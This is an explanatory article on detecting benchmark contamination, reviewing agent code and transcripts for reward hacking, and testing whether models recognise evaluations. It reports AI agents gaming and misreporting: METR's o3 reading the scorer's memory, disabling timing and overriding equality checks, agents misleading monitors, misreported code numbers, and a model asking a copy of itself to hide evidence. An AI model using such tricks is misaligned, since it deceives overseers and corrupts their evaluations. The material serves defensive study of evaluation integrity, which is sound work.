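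Some benchmarks include a canary, a unique string that a model could reproduce only if the string was in its training data. The check works only if the leaked copy included the string.

Another approach samples many answers to the same question and measures how alike they are. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) computes the edit distance between every pair of answers. This is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one answer into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The score is the average of the k smallest nearest-neighbour distances. If four answers have nearest-neighbour distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and k is 2, the score is 0.1. A low score suggests that the model was trained on the question, on the assumption that such training makes its answers more alike. Easy questions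 also get similar answers, so the comparison questions must be about equally hard.

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) argues that written reasoning can hide memorisation, and tests models by making them answer without writing out their reasoning. If a model immediately gives the correct answer to a problem that needs ten steps, that suggests it memorised the answer. This assumes that the model can't do the steps internally, which is less likely to be true as models improve.

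### Why reinforcement learning weakens these signals

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked answers, which raises the probability it assigns to that text, as pretraining does. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own attempts and a program rewards those with the right final answer.

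GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples a group of attempts at each question and gives each attempt the weight

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose four of 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.433 gives each right attempt a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes each right attempt more likely as a whole. The four may use different methods, and none has to resemble the published solution. Training also doesn't teach the model to write the question. Perplexity and Min-K% therefore have little to detect in the benchmark's own text.

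Reinforcement learning does leave another trace by making a model's answers to the same question more alike. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and counted the three-word fragments of symbolic reasoning that appeared in at least half of its answers to a question. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 for training questions and from 840 to 3,476 for unseen ones. Since answers to unseen questions also become more alike, a detector has to tell the two groups apart by how similar the answers are.

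### Three detectors for reinforcement learning

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can leave its usual path when asked. Their method, Self-Critique, has three steps:

1. The model answers the question, always choosing its most likely token. The tester records the entropy at each token, H = −Σ p log p, which measures how undecided the model was.
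2. The tester shows the model its answer and asks for a different solution, then records the entropies again.
3. The score is the cosine similarity of the two entropy sequences, multiplied by the shorter length divided by the longer.

If the cosine is 0.9 and the answers have 400 and 500 tokens, the score is 0.72. A high score suggests that the model stayed on the same path, as it might for a question it was trained on. The method needs token probabilities, but the top few at each step are enough. On AIME 2025, using only the top three lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.70.

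Tao and colleagues built a benchmark called RL-MIA and trained the models themselves so that they would know which items were in the training data. They mixed half the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions into a much larger training set. They also used two kinds of computer-generated logic puzzle, which were very unlikely to be in the models' pretraining data. Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another. Five existing detectors ranged from 0.44 to 0.59 on the first and from 0.42 to 0.54 on the second.

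The AIME figures are uncertain because each competition has only 30 problems. With 15 seen and 15 unseen items, the AUC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.11, so an AUC of 0.72 is only about two standard errors above chance.

Zhang and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method, Min-kNN Distance, needs no probabilities. With 32 answers per question and k set to 10, its AUC averaged 0.70 across eight models. For one of these models, paraphrasing the training questions lowered the AUC only from 0.72 to 0.71, so the method doesn't depend much on exact wording.

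Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, look inside the model at its representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the input. They generate similar questions, blank out key information in all of them, and measure three things at every layer:

- how far the representation of the original question moves when the information disappears, compared with the similar questions
- how closely the direction of that movement matches the average direction for the similar questions
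- how much the representation varies across paraphrases of the blanked question

If the original moves by 8 units and the similar questions move by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the first measure is (8 − 5) / 1.5 = 2. The combined score averages all three measures over the layers, using known clean items as the reference. It assumes that memorised questions react unusually to lost information and vary less under paraphrase. Its AUC was 0.80, 0.63 and 0.54 on three publicly released models. Gwak and colleagues found that, at a 5% false positive rate, it detected 46%, 19% and 4% of the seen items.

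The three papers disagree about which detector works. These are average AUCs over the models in each:

| Tests by | Perplexity | Self-Critique | Min-kNN Distance | LaRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, 2 models | 0.52 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 8 models | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.70 | – |
| Gwak and colleagues, 3 models | 0.63 | 0.52 | – | 0.66 |

Each paper's method performs best in that paper's own tests. Self-Critique does no better than chance in the other two papers' tests, even though Zhang and colleagues trained four of their eight models following the RL-MIA design. LaRA outperforms plain perplexity by a small margin.

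Differences in difficulty may explain part of these results. In the LaRA tests, the seen items came from each model's training data and the unseen ones from AIME 2026. Before reinforcement learning, the base model for one of the three models solved eight of the 30 seen problems and one of the 30 unseen ones, with five tries at each. A detector that only recognised easier problems would do well on this comparison. Tests that draw both groups from the same source are better evidence. On those, LaRA scored between 0.62 and 0.82, and Min-kNN Distance averaged 0.68, so neither seems to depend on difficulty alone.

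A detector with an AUC of 0.70 is poor at judging single items. If the scores of seen and unseen items follow bell curves of equal width, it finds only about 18% of seen items at a 5% false positive rate. It can still be useful for a whole benchmark, because the averages of 100 seen and 100 comparable unseen items would differ by about five standard errors. But if one set is harder than the other, averaging can also make that difference look like strong evidence that items were in the training data. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) identifies scale and such shifts between datasets as the two main causes of failure. In its tests, existing detectors solved 201 of 335 detection challenges (60%).

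### Signals that fade while the score stays high

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on models they had contaminated themselves. They trained the models on half the questions from each of six mathematics and science benchmarks and held out the other half. They did this both while turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model and after a model had already become one.

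At the earlier point, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean data, with or without the benchmark questions and worked answers. Adding these raised its average score from 38.4% to 47.2%. LiRA, which assumes access to data like the model's training data, detected the contamination with an AUC of 0.89, and three simple likelihood scores averaged 0.73. The other six detectors ranged from 0.50 to 0.66.

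The contaminated model then went through a short period of ordinary reinforcement learning on clean data. These are the results for some of the detectors, with the later point in the last column:

| Detector | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Four existing reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| Loss (average log-probability) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.63 |
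| Min-K% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.62 |
| CDD (similarity of repeated answers) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.56 |

With more reinforcement learning, the performance of Loss and Min-K% fell close to chance. LiRA's performance declined less, but an outside tester would rarely have the data LiRA needs.

The contaminated model kept an advantage after reinforcement learning, scoring 45.6% compared with 40.5% for a model trained on clean data at both stages. This 5.1-point gap is smaller than the 7.1 points Wang and colleagues report because they compare the contaminated model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. However, the contaminated model's confidence on unseen questions rose until it resembled its confidence on seen ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this change to a part of the training objective that many algorithms share, so signs of contamination can fade without anyone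 trying to hide them or selecting models that pass a detector.

In the four models that could already reason, contamination raised average scores by 2.7 to 11.8 points, and almost every detector stayed near chance. Here too, the models' confidence rose about as much on unseen questions as on seen ones. They may have learned something that carries over to similar questions, in which case part of the score gain is real improvement on that kind of problem.

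Finding no contamination in a finished reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers release more intermediate versions of their models. In this experiment, a tester with the version from before reinforcement learning would have been much more likely to find the leak.

### Contamination that fades and partly returns

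The score advantage can also fade. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four small models (0.5 to 4 billion parameters) on 25 billion tokens. In the contaminated runs, the first 2 billion tokens contained five copies of the test items from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks). Matching runs did not include these test items.

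The contaminated models' scores jumped when they were trained on the test items. By the end of pretraining, more than 23 billion tokens later, the gap between contaminated and clean models was close to zero. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions on the benchmarks' separate training questions, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The gap came back, even though this training contained no test items. It was above two points in all but one of the reported comparisons and reached about four.

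To separate real learning from inflation, they also tested the models on benchmarks that they had not leaked. For mathematics, the measure was

(contaminated − clean score on GSM8K) − (contaminated − clean score on GSMPlus)

If contamination adds four points on GSM8K and three on GSMPlus, the difference is one point, even though most of the gain carried over to GSMPlus. After supervised fine-tuning, the advantage from contamination grew only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, it also grew on GSMPlus and on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, though by less than on the leaked ones.

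Reinforcement learning may have turned leaked items into general skill, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems, so a model that remembers an original could do better on its variants. HumanEval is a better check because it doesn't come from MBPP. The error bars also leave out differences between training runs. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of up to 1.9 points if their errors are independent, so a single gap of two points could be chance. The stronger evidence is that the gap appeared in nearly every model and on both tasks.

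A model that shows no advantage on benchmark items after pretraining may still have had them in its training data, so a developer who checks only at that stage could miss the leak.

### Random rewards and Qwen2.5

Contamination can also mislead researchers about their training methods. In 2025 several studies reported that Qwen2.5 models improved at mathematics even when reinforcement learning rewarded their answers at random. Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training.

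Wu and colleagues compared two explanations. Qwen2.5 might have memorised the benchmarks, so that almost any training would elicit the answers, or it might be so good at mathematics that even useless feedback helped. The fragment test had already shown that it could reproduce much of MATH-500. Given only the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench.

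A further test used newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. This counts against the idea that mathematical ability alone explains Qwen's benchmark gains. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, because long sums with decimal answers differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new to the model.

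Prompt format also contributed to the apparent gain on MATH-500. Qwen's base models score much lower when the question comes in the official chat template, and much of the gain only brought the model back to its score without the template.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with incorrect rewards, its perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. This suggests that Qwen got better at producing the answers but worse at modelling the problems. The researchers traced the recall to layers 18 to 20, but they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model could have improved on some of those questions for other reasons, such as format.

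Memorisation probably doesn't fully explain why random rewards raise Qwen2.5's scores on MATH-500. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that random rewards also improved some Llama and QwQ models, and argue that contamination alone can't account for the gains. There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 memorised much of MATH-500, but how much of the gain from random rewards this explains is still disputed. Either way, a higher MATH-500 score in a Qwen2.5 model is poor evidence that a training method works, and Wu and colleagues recommend repeating such experiments on uncontaminated problems and other model families.

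### From "seen" to "inflated"

Most of these methods estimate whether a model saw an item, not how much that exposure raised its score. Suppose a model has seen 300 of 1,000 test items but would have solved 240 of those 300 anyway. Exposure can then add at most 60 right answers, or six percentage points, even though 30% of the test leaked.

| Method | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| N-gram or embedding search | Whether a copy or near copy was in the text searched |
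| Perplexity, Min-K%, CoDeC | Whether the model finds the items familiar |
| Order test | Whether the model learned the benchmark in its published order |
| Completion from a fragment | Whether the model can reproduce the items |
| Self-Critique, Min-kNN Distance, LaRA | Whether reinforcement learning used the items |
| Matching runs with and without the items | Score inflation from a known leak |
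| Scores on equally hard items that the model hasn't seen | Score inflation in a finished model |

Matching runs give the cleanest estimate of what *LeakScale* (2026) calls the causal effect of benchmark exposure, but usually only the developer can afford them, and the result depends on the stage of training. A tester with a finished model can compare its scores on the benchmark with its scores on rewritten items or a fresh test set. ConStat, by Dekoninck and colleagues, detects contamination this way. It doesn't require guessing which items leaked, and it doesn't rely on the signals that fade under reinforcement learning.

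The comparison depends on how closely the two sets match in difficulty. If the new items are hard enough to lower scores by three points, an uncontaminated model will appear to have three points of inflation. Testing several other models on both sets helps separate difficulty from contamination, because harder items should lower every model's score, while contamination causes a drop mainly in models that saw the original set. If the other models also saw it, their scores will fall too, and the comparison will understate the contamination.

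## Reviewing code and transcripts for reading or altering the evaluator

A model can memorise answers before an evaluation, but an agent that writes and runs programs can also get them during the evaluation, because the tests and scoring code are often in its sandbox. It can hard-code the expected answers, edit the tests, read a stored result, or change how the scorer measures time or success. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, a term that also covers shortcuts that neither read nor alter the evaluator. A successful hack looks like a good score, so finding one requires examining the agent's code and actions.

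### METR's cases from 2025

The simplest hack is a hard-coded answer. If a test expects 5,040 for the input 7, a program can return 5,040 whenever it receives a 7, without calculating anything. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes more elaborate cases from OpenAI's o3 model.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer calculated the correct answer first and then compared the program's output with it. o3's program searched the memory of the running scorer for that answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the program seemed to take almost no time.

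In another case o3 changed what "equal" means. This is a simplified version in Python:

```python
class Answer:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

Any result of this class passes a test that checks whether `result == expected`. In a third case, o3's program replaced the scoring function at runtime with one that always reported success.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain these cases. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan in the first case followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. METR detected hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function.

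### How common it is in late 2026

Reported cheating rates depend on the test as well as the model. In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a tracker that runs each model through 25 scenarios several times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than tampering with a scorer. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

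peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports higher rates on an unfinished benchmark of tasks with deliberate openings for cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, nearly all of them in two environments, and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

Results from earlier in 2026 also vary widely. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark. It also describes the software company Cursor's audit of 731 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 Max, in which a language model classified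 63% of the successful bug fixes as known solutions that Claude had retrieved instead of working out.

Hacking on this scale can make a capability measurement almost meaningless. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. The estimate depends on how METR treats such runs:

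| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

### Where hacking is more likely

Two benchmarks from May 2026 help reviewers decide which runs to review most closely. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight environments, five of which involve no coding. Every model gamed most of the environments at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most and the Claude models least. They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The gaming rate rose in every pair, by 32%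 to 170%. Across environments, the average rise was 301% for coding and 43% for the rest.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as searching logs and building a data pipeline. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model but had much less reinforcement learning. Their post-training also differs in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the entire gap.

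Harder tasks also led to more exploits. Thaman made versions of the tasks that took more work to solve honestly but had the same openings for cheating. On these versions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and o3's rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Sonnet's increase could be due to chance, but none of the 13 models cheated less on the harder versions. Finding no exploits on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't cheat on hard ones.

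Code and transcripts still need review even when the model has been told not to cheat. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, naming the specific exploit in the instructions lowered the rate of gaming for nearly every model, but some gaming remained. Users would also rarely know in advance which exploit to name.

### The review in order

A sensible review starts with cheap mechanical checks and leaves the slow reading until last. Each step misses something that a later one may catch:

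| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare files before and after the run | Edited or deleted tests, unexpected new files | Changes made only in memory, and files the agent only read |
| Run tests the optimizer never saw | Answers hard-coded for the visible tests | Shortcuts that also pass the new tests |
| Search the code and logs | Suspicious constants, reads of protected files | Answers in disguise, and actions nobody logged |
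| Have a language model judge the work | Plain hacks that fit no fixed rule | Hacks that depend on context or come with a plausible excuse |
| Have a person read the flagged cases | False alarms | Anything that no earlier step flagged |

### Comparing files and running new tests

A reviewer can compare files by recording a fingerprint of each one before the run and checking it again afterwards. The comparison should include new files as well as the original tests. On GSO, a benchmark that asks models to speed up real software, o3 left the original tests untouched but added a file that Python runs automatically at start-up. This file made Python load a different copy of the numerical library NumPy from the one o3 was supposed to improve, and put fast functions into that copy.

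*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared file checks, held-out tests and language-model judges on the same work. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with a problem statement, a solution file, test cases and a testing script, all of which the agents could edit. For each problem, the researchers held out 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. Nine problems were ambiguous, meaning the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the instructions.

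| Result on the 145 clear problems | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and legitimate | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Hard-coded test answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Edited the tests before passing | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Partial method that suits the tests | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the tests after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

On the ambiguous problems, where an honest solution often could not pass, the agents hard-coded answers in 22% to 44% of cases.

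The file check found six changes, all by Gemini. In five, Gemini deleted the testing files after its solution passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it edited the testing script, but its solution was correct and also passed the original script. None of the six changes raised the score, and the check could not detect the agents that had hard-coded answers.

Of the 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, seven were hacks, three were partial methods, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's partial methods passed every test, including the held-out ones. Most of its hard-coded solutions to clear problems failed even the visible tests, so a reviewer who checks only passing solutions would miss them.

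Adding hidden tests makes a shortcut less likely to pass. A shortcut that gives the right answer on a share q of inputs passes h independent tests with probability q^h. For example, a program that prints 0 for every large input and is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of passing ten tests, but only a 0.5% chance of passing fifty.

More tests of the same kind help less when failures are rare. On GSO, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to speed up a check that row numbers are consecutive, and its version looked only at the first, middle and last numbers. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes because 0, 2 and 4 are in the right places, and the program then returns row 3 instead of row 7. Random lists almost never have this pattern, so the tests didn't catch the error. A reviewer who has read the code can write a test aimed at the shortcut.

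New tests can't reveal that an agent copied a correct answer if it submitted only the result. One of Thaman's tasks asked for certain record numbers from a large log. An o3 run found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them, which took two steps instead of about eight. Because the answers were right, the copying was visible only in the transcript of the agent's actions.

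### Searching the code and the logs

Reviewers should search the code for long constants, branches that match particular inputs, paths outside the task folder, and any code that touches the timer, the comparison operator or the scorer's functions. This search can miss disguised answers, such as the stolen ones in BestPetting's entry in the PetFinder.my contest, which looked like random identifiers. It can also miss answers that a program builds when it starts. When asked to speed up NumPy's exponential function, GPT-5 had the program calculate a table of all 65,536 possible results for one number format and look them up. A search for long constants would not have found the table, because it did not appear in the code.

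Logs record what the agent read as well as what it wrote. Thaman logged every command and file access and applied fixed rules to the logs, such as flagging any access to the grader's folder. In a manual check of 50 flagged runs, 47 flags were correct. The other three were borderline because the agent had listed a folder's contents but not used them.

The agent's written reasoning can speed up the search, but it isn't always available. When models showed their reasoning, they explicitly justified 72% of exploits, usually by saying the shortcut was more efficient. Searching only the reasoning would miss the other 28%.

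Reading the scorer is not always cheating, which limits how well fixed rules can detect hacks. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' environments, the user tells the model that a file called reward.py will check its work. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing, it read reward.py, which checked only the format, and then made up a summary. The log shows that the model read the file, but this was a hack because the model made up the summary.

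Some gaming can be detected only by comparing transcripts. In another environment, a customer service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work. A single omission could be an oversight, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured how much more often a model left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. A model that omits it in 30% of angry conversations and 5% of friendly ones has a gaming rate of 25%.

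Blocking ways to read or alter the evaluator is often easier than monitoring them. Thaman restricted file access, protected the files used for scoring, checked each step and randomised intermediate results. The share of runs with exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

### Asking a language model to judge

An LLM judge can recognise a hack that no rule describes. In EvilGenie, the judge received the problem and the final solution, and classified the solution as a hack, a partial method or a legitimate attempt. Gabor and colleagues compared several judges on 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code. On the clear problems, GPT-5 missed no known hacks and raised one false alarm, while GPT-4.1 made no errors. On the ambiguous problems, each model missed two hacks and raised two false alarms. The held-out tests added little to what the judges found.

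This is weaker evidence for judges than it seems, because Codex and Claude Code produced only four hacks on the clear problems. A judge that catches 47% of hacks would still catch all four about 5% of the time. The solutions were also short, and ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, found that judges did much worse on large code repositories.

GSO's HackDetector gives GPT-5 the relevant tests, an expert's patch, the model's patch and a rubric that separates real improvement from gaming. GPT-5 judges each patch several times independently, and the majority verdict decides. The detector classed about 30% of attempts as hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. Few of these ran fast enough to count as successes, so hacks made up only 1% to 5% of attempts at GSO's normal speed threshold. Even so, correcting for them moved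 o3 from second to sixth place.

GSO's developers refined the detector by checking hundreds of the hacks it had found. That reduces false alarms, but it reveals little about hacks the detector missed. Repeated votes by one model have a similar weakness, because they cancel out random errors but not mistakes the model makes every time.

### Judging a transcript alone or among others

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether judges detect reward hacks better when they can compare transcripts. Its dataset, TRACE, has 517 transcripts of coding sessions, of which 268 contain hacks, spanning 54 types, and 249 contain none. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers checked them. Judges saw each transcript either alone or in a group of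 five or ten.

The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a macro-F1 score of 45% on single transcripts and 63% on groups. This score is not the share of hacks caught. Labeling each transcript in the full dataset by coin toss would score about 50%, and a judge with no false alarms would score 45% if it caught only about an eighth of the hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 similarly raised no false alarms on single transcripts but missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it saw ten transcripts together.

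Most of the benefit came from going from one transcript to five, and groups with more clean transcripts worked better. A reviewer should therefore mix a suspicious transcript with several from similar tasks that are probably clean. This may fail if agents share their code, because a hack that most of them have copied will look normal.

The judges were fairly good at identifying edited tests and answers tailored to particular tests, but much worse at identifying hacks that depend on context, including leaked information and misuse of tools. They tended to call the work clean if the user in the transcript approved it or the agent openly described its shortcut. They also tended to treat a useless program as merely bad engineering. A rubric can include an instruction to ignore the user's approval, but Deshpande and colleagues found that a more explicit prompt did not fix the error with useless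 programs.

Using several judges may help less than expected. The three best judges came from different developers but agreed on 90.9% of verdicts, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

### Reading the flagged cases

A person has to decide what the flags mean, and some cases are ambiguous. If a test is wrong, an agent that corrects it may be doing what a good programmer would do. METR also counted it as hacking when o3 wrote code to read answers from the sandbox, even though the answers were not there.

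Reviewers can also dismiss real hacks. When peralice skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that the grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations made the flags look like grader errors. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, and the differences changed what the solution did. Reviewers should compare the explanation with the code line by line, and run the code where possible.

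### Anthropic's August 2026 study

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, August 2026) combined most of these checks with strict limits on what its AI agents could access. The agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, sharing results and code. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training a small model on one chip.

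Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. On each, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(trained model's score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method with shares of 40%, 40% and 5% scores 20%, whereas the ordinary average would be 28%. A method that leaves one benchmark unimproved scores zero. An agent therefore gains little by exploiting a single weak benchmark.

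In Anthropic's April study, agents submitted predictions and recovered labels from the scores. Here they submitted a trained model, and a separate program tested it on examples they never saw. The data for another held-out benchmark belonged to a different user account, and the operating system prevented the agents from reading it. The agents received only summary scores.

Each method also had to pass two checks before scoring:

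1. The agent wrote a short paper describing the method, its data and its training settings. The system froze this paper before any results existed, so the agent could not later invent a reason for a lucky result.
2. One Claude Opus 4.8 monitor read the code and rejected it if it used benchmark data, or training data from the agent or a larger model. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed in any important way.

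Approval applied only to the exact code the monitors had reviewed. If the agent changed that code, the evaluator would not score it until the monitors approved the new version.

After each run, Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' full transcripts, including their reasoning, in sections and rated each section from 1 (legitimate) to 5 (the agent had carried out a cheat). Any section rated 4 or higher was enough to flag the transcript, even if the attempt to cheat had failed. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every flagged transcript in full.

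Of 1,601 methods, 39 (2.4%) involved confirmed cheating:

| Type of attempt | Methods | Reached the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the same method in the hope of a luckier score | 26 | 1 |
| Copying a benchmark's format in the training data | 10 | 0 |
| Misleading the reviewer about a forbidden plan | 8 | 0 |

The rows add up to more than 39 because some attempts fell into two categories. None of the 39 became the method that the study reported for its problem.

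The agents' intentions were clear from their reasoning. One called re-running "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Another planned to describe its format-copying data as "genuinely generic" to get it past the monitor.

Re-running was the only trick that worked. Neither isolation nor code review can prevent it, because the code is legitimate and the agent needs only its score. Picking the best of about 150 scored methods also favors lucky results, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so counting only deliberate re-runs understates how much luck raised the top scores.

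The held-out results are better evidence that the methods work. For all ten problems, the method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods. As a final test, they ran Petri, an automated audit that holds new conversations with the model, and the chosen methods outperformed the original models in almost every comparison. This evidence doesn't depend on the monitor catching every cheat, because the agents couldn't access the held-out data and received no Petri scores to optimise against in these runs.

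### What a count says about missed attempts

The 39 confirmed cases are a minimum. If the monitor catches a share t of all attempts, the true number is about 39/t. If it catches 90% of attempts, there were about 43. If it catches 25%, there were about 156, which is nearly a tenth of all methods. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to evade detection, so the same monitor might catch a smaller share of attempts by agents that tried harder.

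Planting known cheats is the most direct way to estimate t. If a monitor catches 30 out of 30, its true catch rate for cheats of that kind is at least 90%, with 95% confidence. This result doesn't apply to subtler cheats that nobody thought to plant.

Checking a random sample of unflagged runs also helps, but the sample has to be large. Thaman checked 50 and found no missed exploits, but up to 5.8% of unflagged runs could still contain them, which could nearly double the 6.5% average. In the August study, if a sample of 50 contained no missed attempts, there could still be about 90 among the 1,562 unflagged methods. Finding none in a sample of about 300 would reduce that to 16.

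Using two different detection methods on the same runs can give a rough estimate of how many hacks both missed. METR searched one set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. The first method found three hacks and the second found four, with two in common. If the methods make independent errors, the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found together. If both tend to catch blatant hacks and miss subtle ones, the true total is higher.

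A falling count is therefore hard to interpret. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could also catch worse behaviour. It wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less visible misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

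## Testing whether a model recognises the test and acts on it

A solution can raise its score by recognising that it is being tested and changing its behaviour, without knowing the answers or tampering with the scorer. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency sent the company a notice of violation describing engine software that used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect emissions tests. The software ran the emission controls in full during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

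Researchers at West Virginia University found the first evidence of Volkswagen's emissions cheating by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens that met the emissions limit in the laboratory exceeded it on the road, one by a factor of 5 to 20 and the other by a factor of 15 to 35. Repeating the official test would never have exposed this difference.

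Investigating a language model requires three measurements: whether it can distinguish a test from real use, whether its output states that it is being tested, and whether its behaviour changes. The results can differ, as with Volkswagen's software, which detected the test and changed the car's behaviour but produced no readable statement that it had done so.

### Asking the model to identify tests

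The simplest way to measure recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model works through a task with tools. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, revised the method and applied it to newer models:

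1. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use.
2. They drew up 20 questions about where a transcript came from, such as whether someone would use the output or score it.
3. For each model, they used a fifth of the transcripts to find the set of up to five questions that best separated tests from real use.
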